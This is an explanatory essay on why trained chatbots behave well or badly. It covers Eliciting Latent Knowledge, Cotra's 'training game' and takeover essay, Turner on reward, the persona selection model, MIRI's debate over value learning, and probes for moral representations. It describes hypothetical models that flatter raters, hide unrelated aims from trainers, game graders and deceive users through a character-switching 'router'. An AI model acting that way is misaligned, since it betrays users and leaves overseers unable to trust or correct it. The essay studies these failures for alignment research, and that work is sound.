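*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known version of the argument. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecast videos and say which look good, and the system picks its actions accordingly. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but their videos still look perfect.

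The predictor must contain information about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict the doctored video. The owners therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases people can't judge.

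Two kinds of reporter would answer all the easy cases correctly. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. When people can't detect the tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

People supplied the training answers, so the human simulator reproduces the process that generated them. If a person mislabels even one case, the human simulator repeats the mistake, and training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly. Yet Christiano and colleagues treat mislabelling as the easier half of the problem. They suggest penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, training an AI critic to point out how a rater might be wrong, and rechecking or discarding labels that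 have an unusually large influence on the reporter.

They worry more about the case where the labels are perfect. Both reporters then have the same loss, so the outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions sooner than others that fit equally well. Honesty may not be the simpler solution, even though it takes only one model of the world. Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while the people in this world see only coarse totals and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or sit still. A direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, but a human simulator needs only the rough rules by which people expect objects to behave. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow faster than the rules, and the human simulator can eventually become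 simpler.

This example shows that simplicity can't be relied on to favour honesty. It doesn't show that failure is likely, because Christiano and colleagues were looking for any plausible case in which a training method fails. The obvious fixes have problems too. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could get around this by using the predictor's activity as a random seed to choose among the things a person might believe.

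A chatbot has no separate reporter, but when somebody asks whether a business plan is sound, it can similarly answer either from its own information about such plans or from a guess at what the person reading the answer will find convincing. Finding the information inside the network would not show which it does, because the human simulator's network also contains the fact that the diamond is gone.

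### Models that play the training game

A model with bad habits can score the same on a fixed set of tasks as a model with a general aim of winning approval. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) gives a reason to expect the general aim when tasks are varied and models are capable. The essay describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to predict text and other data, then trains it by reinforcement learning, largely on human ratings, across a very wide range of difficult tasks.

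Cotra expects Alex to acquire situational awareness, the ability to reason well about being a machine learning model, how its trainers score it and their psychology. She compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays. Alex can then "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to Magma's researchers and knowingly departing from what they intended whenever that raises its score.

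The opportunities come from ordinary human failings. If the Catholic Church of the 1400s had trained Alex, Alex would have scored better by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. People are also drawn to quick fixes, neglect rare disasters and are slow to notice harms spread thinly over many people, such as air pollution. A model could improve the results its raters see at the expense of results they overlook.

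The essay's *Appendices* add the step missing from the arithmetic. They argue that when many tasks are unlike anything earlier in training, fixed habits often fail, and working out how to get the most reward in each case probably works better. If so, varied training favours a general policy of seeking reward over a collection of local habits.

Cotra also considers the obvious remedies. Magma could have well-informed people score the answers Alex gives to less informed people, for example by having sixth graders score its conversations with third graders, and so on. Alex would learn not to flatter the person it is talking to, but the chain has to end with a best-informed group, and Alex could answer everyone as if that group were scoring it. Magma could also lower a score after discovering a deception, but Alex could then aim for the highest final recorded score. According to Cotra, straightforward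 honesty can at best score as well as these strategies, and only if training includes no case where Alex could see that dishonesty would score higher.

Cotra deliberately assumed a company that races ahead and takes only basic precautions, so the story is a baseline rather than a forecast. Cotra also assumed that the model reasons about its graders. Cotra thought experiments on the models of 2022 were uninformative because those models lacked the awareness and creativity to do this. Newer models are a better test, and researchers have since measured flattery and reward-seeking in them.

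### Pleasing people and pursuing something else

A model can score well without caring about the user's interests or the rater's approval. Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) illustrates this with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can use interviews and work trials but can't check references. Three kinds of applicants can all interview well: saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests; sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and schemers, who have their own plans for the money.

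The schemer's aim may have nothing to do with people. In Cotra's example, a company trains a model to design drugs. Early in training, learning more chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model develops a drive to understand these subjects. Once it can reason about its own training, it designs drugs exactly as its trainers want, because otherwise they would train the drive away.

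Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put most weight on this possibility. In the book's online supplement, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and would most likely end up with a jumble of such preferences. Any of these would lead it to paint the barn red, but they would lead to different results if the AI became much more capable or entered a new environment.

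Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is that evolution selected people for reproducing, yet most people don't try to have as many children as possible. In an online poll, they asked whether people would pay a dollar for a million of next year's babies to each carry one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 children. Nearly half said no. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, but few people would dispute the general point about human motives.

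This argument cuts against the approval view as well. If training need not instil the aim it rewards, it need not instil an aim of winning approval either. The possibilities also lead to different behaviour:

| What the model has learned | The rater is mistaken | A better-informed rater takes over | Nobody will judge the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do what is good | Good reply | Good reply | Good reply |
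| To win approval | Reply the rater likes | Good reply, if the new rater can recognise it | Little to guide it |
| Habits that raters liked | Habitual reply | Habitual reply, until further training changes it | Habitual reply |
| An unrelated aim that it hides | Reply the rater likes | Reply the new rater likes | Whatever serves the aim |

A model that seeks approval and a model with a hidden aim behave alike as long as someone is judging them. Testing for a hidden aim is therefore very hard, because a test is a form of judging. Researchers can more easily distinguish approval-seeking from habit by telling a model that a different kind of person will grade it and seeing whether its answers change.

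### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner, who wrote a doctorate on reinforcement learning, starts from the same fact about evolution and draws a more hopeful conclusion. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it is a mistake to assume that selecting a system for high reward produces a system that seeks reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the routines that were active at the time, which recognise rubbish and put it away, but it does not automatically make the robot want button presses.

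Turner adds that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the robot always works in a blue room, putting rubbish away goes with blue walls as reliably as with reward, yet nobody expects the robot to come to value blue walls. A commenter on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* uses similar reasoning about the direct translator to question the assumption that reward can produce an honest reporter only if the grader judges honesty perfectly in every possible situation.

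The essay shows that a model's high score doesn't prove that it aims at the score, but it does less to weaken the argument from rater error. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A model can flatter people without meeting that definition. If a tendency to soothe people produced the reassuring replies in the medical example, the rater's points strengthen that tendency, and users with serious symptoms are just as badly off whether or not the model has a concept of points.

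In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano objected that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should select that policy over time. Lukas Finnveden added that a model may never learn to choose reward over the task if the two differ only in exotic cases, such as seizing the button. With the human ratings used to train chatbots, they differ slightly almost everywhere, so a model could nearly always gain a little by reasoning about what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward need not be decisive, because other features of the training method can favour a different policy.

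Turner's robot also starts training with no information about reward, whereas a language model has already learned about reinforcement learning from text before it receives any feedback. The *Appendices* to Cotra's essay suggest that such a model might start trying to maximise reward almost immediately. Turner noted in 2022 that text training might make a difference, and has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than the original essay implied.

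### Which concepts are easiest to build on

Pretraining could also favour good behaviour. Turner thinks that training changes a network most easily by building on concepts it already has, as someone who runs from wolves can easily learn to run from bears. Human writing is full of honest doctors, patient teachers and loyal friends, but contains almost nothing about how a particular pool of contractors marks answers. When feedback rewards a helpful reply, the model therefore already has the concept of a helpful adviser, but would have to learn the raters' habits in detail from scratch. If acting as a helpful adviser earns approval in 95 cases out of 100, the model might keep doing that and never learn to win approval in the other 5.

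Christiano and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. A system that predicts the world well already needs a good model of how people think, and a human simulator could reuse it. A language model has similarly learned to predict what millions of people write when they are pleased, fooled or offended. Text also describes flatterers at length, so telling people what they want to hear is as familiar a concept as honest advice. The argument from existing concepts is therefore a good reason to doubt that feedback teaches an elaborate model of the contractors, but a weak reason to doubt that it teaches ordinary people-pleasing.

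Some approval-seeking may also come from the text that models learn to predict. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* uses the term "approval reward" for the human drive that makes other people's approval feel good. It argues that language models show some of the resulting behaviour because they are shaped so heavily by imitating people. If that is right, removing human raters would not remove all of the flattery.

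Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model, but they argue in another part of the book's supplement that this helps only a little, because caring about the right things in exactly the right way is a narrow target. Their claim is about superintelligent systems, which would push any small error to extremes. A chatbot that gives advice about symptoms can be useful with a much rougher grasp of what is good for people.

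### How much reinforcement learning can change

Another defence of current training is that feedback changes models too little to make them seek approval. The KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, and InstructGPT's feedback training was small compared with its text training. If the starting model already tends to give good advice, a few mistaken ratings may not outweigh that tendency.

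The reweighting formula shows how much the rater's mistakes can change the model's replies. Take one of the 5 medical requests that the rater misjudges, and suppose that the starting model gives the good reply 90% of the time and the falsely reassuring one 10% of the time. The rater mistakenly scores the reassuring reply one point higher. With a penalty strength of β = 1, the reassuring reply's share rises to 23%. At β = 0.25 it rises to 86%, and at β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. A stronger penalty limits the increase, but no positive value of β brings the share below its original 10%. A stronger penalty also slows improvement on the other 95 requests, so developers have a reason to keep it modest.

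Developers now also use far more reinforcement learning than OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and they use it on longer and harder tasks. With more training, small, consistent scoring advantages have more effect on a model's behaviour, and graders make more mistakes on harder tasks. Cotra calls it "dangerous and brittle" to hope that training will be powerful enough to produce transformative systems but too weak to replace good behaviour with behaviour that reliably scores higher.

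However, much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning involves mathematics and computer code, which programs can check. This training gives models no practice in flattering people, because flattery has no effect on a program. It can give them practice in exploiting graders, since test suites, like people, consistently miss some kinds of error. If models learn separate habits for separate kinds of task, tricks that work on test suites should have little effect on how they answer a worried patient. But heavier training on code should also make them more inclined to tell the patient what a rater would like to hear if they learn a general aim of satisfying whatever grades them.

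## The view that text teaches human values and feedback selects a character

A third explanation is that chatbots' good behaviour comes mostly from the training text. To predict what people write, a model has to predict kind and cruel writers, honest advisers and flatterers, so it learns a great deal about what each values. Human feedback then makes one of these characters the default. On this view, a chatbot comforts a widower by continuing the conversation as a kind, well-informed adviser would, and it learned what such advisers are like before any rater saw its answers.

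Supporters of this view can accept most of the approval argument, but they disagree with it about what a rater's choice changes. According to the approval argument, rewarding a flattering reply teaches a model that flattery is rewarded. Supporters of the persona view instead see the reward as evidence that the chatbot is the sort of character who flatters, which may change its answers to unrelated requests.

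### From natural abstractions to simulated writers

In *Alignment By Default*, an early version of this view, Wentworth (2020) asked whether ordinary training might produce an AI system with human values without anybody designing it to. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people would contain all the information about their values, but nobody could easily point to the values in it, just as nobody could easily point to the trees in a similar simulation of a forest. Yet many neural networks represent trees simply, with a single neuron or direction. Wentworth explained this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest, such as the exact position of each molecule. A network with limited capacity needs such summaries to predict well. Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70% that networks trained to predict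 would also form a simple representation of human values.

The feedback that comes afterwards is only a stand-in for what people value, but a model that already represents human values could use them to predict the ratings, and might never learn how the raters actually judge. For this to work, the ratings have to be accurate enough to point to human values but noisy enough to hide the raters' particular mistakes. Wentworth doubted that any data would meet both conditions, and gave this step a 10–20% chance of working and the whole path about 10%. Wentworth most expected to end up with a system optimised to look as though it worked, which Christiano and colleagues also feared from the human simulator.

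Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explained how text could teach a model about the people who write it. Bender and Koller had pointed out that writers' intentions are missing from the training data. Andreas replied that a model can infer them, and that it predicts better if it does. For example, someone who has just written that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, which affect what they write next. Andreas claimed that models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence what the models write. The second claim needs separate evidence because it is about what governs the models' behaviour.

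Andreas tested both claims on an invented encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling their authors. About a third of the articles it then generated were consistent with a type A author, a third with a type B author, and the rest only with a type O author. A linear probe identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's activity partway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time.

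Real text gives similar results for simple attitudes. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activity of one neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing its value made the network write praise or complaints. An opinion of a product is much simpler than a moral outlook, but the network learned to represent that opinion without labels and used it to generate text.

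The encyclopedia network has no beliefs about the statements it writes. It can write like an A author or a B author, depending on its internal state. Also in 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus gave this idea its popular name by calling base models simulators. The laws of physics allow for both nurses and murderers without favouring either, and a simulator can likewise produce characters with almost any aims. A base model may therefore contain detailed information about kindness but have no tendency to be kind until something selects a character.

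### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah apply these ideas to finished chatbots. They don't claim the basic idea is original, and mainly aim to state it clearly and collect the evidence. They begin with a story that a base model helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model has to keep track of what each person wants and knows.

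Developers can turn a base model into a basic chatbot without further training by laying out a document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model predict the Assistant's lines. The Assistant is a character in that document, distinct from the network that produces its lines, just as Hamlet is distinct from Shakespeare. Marks and colleagues argue that this remains roughly true after post-training, which fills in the Assistant's knowledge, humour, preferences and values.

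The formal statement in *The persona selection model* has four parts:

1. Training on text gives the model a probability distribution over personas, including hypotheses about the Assistant. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Each post-training example is evidence. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would give the trained answer gain weight, and the others lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears.
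4. The Assistant's traits are a key influence on how the chatbot behaves, so the way to predict a chatbot is to ask what the Assistant would do.

This is also Bayesian inference, but about characters rather than individual replies. In Korbak and colleagues' interpretation, training changes the probabilities of particular replies to a particular request, which gives no information about other requests. A character has some tendency to give each possible reply to every request, so evidence about character from one subject also helps predict replies on others.

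### A worked example

Suppose a user shares a weak draft of a novel, the model praises it, and a rater rewards the praise. Suppose also that the model starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of praising a weak draft | Weight × chance | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid adviser | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 9% |
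| People-pleaser | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Salesman | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 25% |

The products add up to 0.32, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. The chance that the model praises the next weak draft rises from 32% to 66%.

The update also affects requests unlike the one in training. Suppose the candid adviser would recommend a needless paid upgrade 1% of the time, the people-pleaser 10% and the salesman 70%. The update would then raise the model's rate of recommending the upgrade from about 11% to about 24%, although no rater rewarded it for selling anything.

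The same words can be much weaker evidence in another context. If the user had asked for a gushing message for a friend's birthday card, all three characters would probably have written one. With chances of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, the weights change only slightly, to 59%, 31% and 10%. If a chatbot has to keep its developer's instructions confidential, Marks and colleagues therefore recommend training it to say that it can't share them. Training it to say that it doesn't know them would be evidence that the Assistant lies.

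Rater error is still a problem under the persona view, and can be a worse one. Suppose a rater judges 95 medical requests correctly and wrongly rewards false reassurance on 5. If a candid adviser would give the good reply to each of the 95 requests 95% of the time and a people-pleaser 90%, those examples together favour the candid adviser by about 170 to 1. If the candid adviser would give the falsely reassuring reply to each of the other 5 requests 5% of the time and the people-pleaser 70%, those five examples favour the people-pleaser by more than 500,000 to 1. A rewarded falsehood can be much stronger evidence about character than a good reply to an easy question, because almost any character would give the good reply.

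A character who is candid about everything except frightening symptoms would fit all 100 examples better than either, so the outcome also depends on how much weight the model gave such mixed characters after training on the text. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that contradictory feedback from raters could leave a wide spread of possible Assistants, so that the chatbot behaves like a different character in different contexts.

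These calculations assume the strictest version of the theory, in which training works exactly like Bayesian updating. Real training adjusts a network in small steps, so one example would not normally transform a chatbot. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

A more serious weakness is that the predictions depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. For example, candid people may often praise a beginner's weak draft out of kindness. If the probability that they do so is 0.5 instead of 0.05, the candid adviser is still the most likely character after the update, at 51%. Anyone who picks these probabilities after seeing a result can explain nearly any result. The theory would be much easier to test if researchers first measured which traits go together in a base model's characters, then predicted the effect of a new kind of training.

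### Evidence that chatbots draw on characters from text

Chatbots sometimes talk as if they were human, although their developers have little reason to train them to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

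Language models also learn from fiction about AI. Marks and colleagues began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that its goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the model seems to have drawn on a familiar kind of AI character. Its answer is weak evidence about Claude's real aims and better evidence about the sources it draws on.

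If the persona view is right, the stories people tell about AI should affect how chatbots behave. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems to a model's training text. The finished assistant behaved better when the descriptions were of good behaviour and worse when they were of bad behaviour. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so and had not been rewarded for it.

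Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the traits that post-training adjusts already exist in the base model, in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They took 17 versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its text training. They had each version write stories about a character called Alex in situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet. They described Alex as intent on harm in some cases and as harmless in others. They calculated a steering direction for "evil" from the two sets of stories, and found directions for sycophancy, rudeness and humour in the same way.

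Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of the text training. Directions from these early versions could still steer the finished chatbot, so post-training had not replaced them. Most of the reduction in evil and sycophantic behaviour came from direct preference optimisation. This fits the claim that feedback strengthens or weakens existing traits.

However, the early directions were crude, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the directions at the end of text training (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). A model that has read so little can probably imitate a villain without knowing much about what harms people. The experiment supports the claim that traits come from text, but it does not show how much understanding of human needs comes with them. The persona view also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, and that explanation has become one of the main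 arguments for the view.

### What might lie behind the character

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network might have aims. Marks and colleagues treat this as an open question and describe a range of possibilities.

At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien monster. On this view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. It could change what the Assistant says to suit those aims, much as an actor playing Hamlet could use the part to argue for higher actors' salaries. It could also stop playing the Assistant in an unusual situation. At the other extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system. It runs the simulation but has no aims, so every aim in the chatbot's behaviour belongs to a character.

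An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a lying Alice. Or it might learn a router that selects Bob when the Olympics come up and Alice most of the time. Bob doesn't know the answer, so neither character lies, but the chatbot still deceives its users. Similarly, a router trained to keep people talking could select whichever character holds their attention, even if no character wants to do that.

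The network might also simulate the Assistant indirectly, through another human-like character. This could be an actor who plays the Assistant, or an author whose story has the Assistant start out helpful and then become corrupt, like the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*.

| Behind the Assistant | Where the governing values lie | How a chatbot with a kind Assistant could still do harm |
|---|---|---|
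| A network with its own aims | In the network | The network overrides or abandons the character |
| A router | Partly in the choice of character | It switches to a character that scores better |
| Another simulated person | In that actor or author | The actor distorts the part, or the plot turns |
| A neutral simulator | In the Assistant | The simulation is poor, or the context brings out a worse version |

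Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect something near the neutral end. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. It also trains the model to behave as a helpful, knowledgeable person in the training text might, so adapting an existing character should be easier than building a new source of aims. Evolution similarly adapted one set of forelimb bones to many purposes.

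But neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level through reinforcement learning without human examples. These networks had no character to adapt, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without one. More reinforcement learning after text training gives such behaviour more opportunity to develop in language models. Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that the persona model did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

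One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences can also appear when the model writes a user's words. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between asking an innocuous probability question and asking for help poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model chose the result that led to the probability question 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances. The network might have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might have carried over into the other characters it simulates.

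Outside a chat format, however, finished models often behave much like base models. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued them as if they were part of a computer file. We might expect a network with strong aims of its own to show them more consistently. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the work, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that they are the whole explanation or will remain a good one.

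### Knowing what people value and caring about it

An older dispute is about how much it helps that a model knows what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warned about advanced AI long before ChatGPT. In one of Yudkowsky's best-known examples, a person asks a wish-granting machine to move their mother farther from the centre of a burning building. The wish leaves out nearly everything the person cares about, and the machine grants it by throwing her out of the building.

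GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would not make that mistake. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic. Barnett distinguishes three achievements. A system may understand human values but lie about them or stay silent. It may give people a function they can use to judge how good or bad an outcome is. Or it may care, in the sense of acting to bring about good outcomes. Barnett thinks the second achievement is close because GPT-4 openly answers ethical questions nearly as well as an ordinary person.

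Barnett also argues that MIRI used to present this as a hard part of the problem. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares blamed an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he agrees that MIRI always expected that making an AI care about them would be an additional difficulty.

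Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the post that he had "never since 1996" expected a superintelligence to struggle to predict what people would approve of. He argues that the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes them hard to instil as a system's preferences, however well the system predicts them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had conceded that language ability arrived earlier than he and Yudkowsky expected, but he didn't see that as evidence that a major part of the problem had become easier.

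In a summary that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate, one participant wrote that a program no longer needs a full description of human values, because it can contain a short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Another participant objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves anything. Others replied that a language model could be part of the system itself, with access to all its information, and could judge every decision as it arose. That removes the practical drawbacks of phoning a stranger, but it doesn't explain what would make the system act on the answers, which was MIRI's original question.

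Barnett takes up that question elsewhere. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allows that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but considers it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the natural way, as a person's would. The two sides therefore disagree about specific premises:

| Premise | Barnett | Yudkowsky and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| A language model can know what people value | Accepts | Accept |
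| MIRI used to treat obtaining a usable statement of human values as a major difficulty in itself | Accepts | Deny |
| Having such a statement makes the overall problem noticeably easier | Accepts | Deny, unless somebody shows how to use it |
| A model's good behaviour is good evidence that it cares | Accepts, with some uncertainty | Deny |

The second premise is about the history of the argument, and settling it would not show how a model will behave. The fourth matters most for chatbots. Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's outlook, took a middle position in the same discussion. Kovarik wrote that current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the hard part is making powerful systems care robustly, which means without competing aims, without confusing what is good with what people approve of, and without breaking down under much stronger optimisation. Kovarik would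 become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist attempts to talk them out of their rules, without extra input or output filters.

Under the persona selection model, knowledge could turn into something like care. Text describes many people who care about others, and a network that simulates one of them uses its representation of that concern to produce the character's next words. If the network is a neutral simulator and a caring character is selected, the chatbot's behaviour comes from that character's concern, and the gap between knowing and caring is smaller than Yudkowsky's distinction suggests. A network with aims of its own would give the same advice in ordinary conversations, but it could be using the same knowledge to work out what a caring adviser would say, and saying it for some other reason.

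## Whether models hold internal representations of harm and goodness

Both sides of the dispute over GPT-4 accept that a language model can know what people value, and they judged this mostly from what the model writes. Researchers have since searched the internal activity of many models for representations of harm, care and pain, including in base models, which are trained without human feedback. If a base model represents harm, it has learned more than patterns of words, and human feedback isn't needed to teach the concept. This would not establish whether the model uses that representation when it answers someone.

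### What would count as representing harm

Philosophers have studied the similar question of whether models represent truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for treating a pattern of activity as a belief. Each standard is a matter of degree, and all four apply to representations of harm with little change.

| Standard | For a belief | For harm |
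|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | Readings pick out plainly harmful acts |
| Coherence | Rewording a claim leaves the reading alone, and negating it reverses the reading | "Ann poisoned Bob" and "Bob drank Ann's poison" read alike, and "Ann never poisoned Bob" does not |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the activity works on every subject | The same direction serves for poisonings, evictions and insults |
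| Use | The model relies on the pattern in choosing its output | Changing the pattern changes the advice |

A probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reason. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that other researchers trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes scored over 80% on common facts. Adding negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", lowered accuracy to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Some training on other negated sentences did not fix this. The probes had found a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

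A probe can also pass its tests but fail on the models that people most want to check. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models instructed to lie and on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief. Detectors that read internal activity worked well on the first group, especially on more capable models, but much worse on the second. Only a method that reads the model's written reasoning still worked well on the second group, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. A harm probe that works on ordinary text might similarly fail on a model trained to conceal what it represents.

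### What base models already have

The broadest search for moral representations uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that people's moral judgements rest on several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports a search for all five concerns in 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models are seven pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version.

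The team started with about 200 one-sentence scenes for each concern. In one of the care scenes, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. Another set shows people breaking a social convention without doing anything morally wrong. The team ran every scene through a model, recorded the activity at the last token, and subtracted the average for the convention scenes from the average for each concern. The convention scenes are a useful control because they also show people doing what they are not supposed to do, so subtracting them should remove some of what moral wrongs share with breaches of manners.

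The main test used Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The models received only the text of each post, and the team measured how far the resulting activity lay along each direction. In all 35 combinations of seven base models and five concerns, posts that expressed the concern scored higher on average than non-moral posts. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 times the standard deviation within each group.

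These gaps are small. In the median base model, the authority direction scores a randomly chosen post about authority above a randomly chosen comparison post 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For loyalty the figure is 56%. Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest base model, averages 66% over the five concerns. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because the team measured each one at the layer where the separation was largest in the expected direction.

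A base model demonstrably has some information about each of the five concerns, in a form that carries over from tidy invented scenes to the way people argue on Reddit. It may well have much more, since a difference of averages is a crude method and Reddit posts are messy, so weak results don't prove that the information is weak. But these directions detect the concerns too weakly to be used as a moral filter.

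The models also do not quite follow the theory's grouping of care with fairness, and of loyalty with authority and sanctity. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and in all 14 the directions for loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart. If a model represents unfairness as close to disobedience, its concept of wrongdoing may depend a good deal on rules and who enforces them, though the distances alone can't establish that.

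### What post-training changes

Every base model already separated all five concerns to some degree, and post-training only changed how strongly. The changes differed between model families. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations, and in Mistral-7B the gap for sanctity grew by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B all five gaps shrank, by between 0.09 and 0.34. The gaps in the largest Llama model hardly changed.

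The clearest effect of post-training was to make the directions more consistent in the two Llama pairs. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers, with moral posts scoring below the comparison posts. After post-training, this happened in 4% of the layers. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the share fell from 25% to 3%.

This fits what Moskvoretskii and colleagues found for character traits, which also appeared during text training and survived post-training. It counts against the strictest version of the statistics-only view, because if the models stored nothing more general than word sequences, directions built from one kind of text would not sort a very different kind. It does little to distinguish the approval view from the persona view, since both predict that a base model will have learned about harm.

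### Harm and the decision to refuse

What looks like a representation of harm in a post-trained model might be something shallower, a signal that the model refuses this kind of request. Raters rewarded refusals of harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by collecting harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused.

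They read the activity at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, the activity grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept produced activity similar to that of other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, the activity grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse, and the activity for those same requests now resembled that of the harmless ones it accepts.

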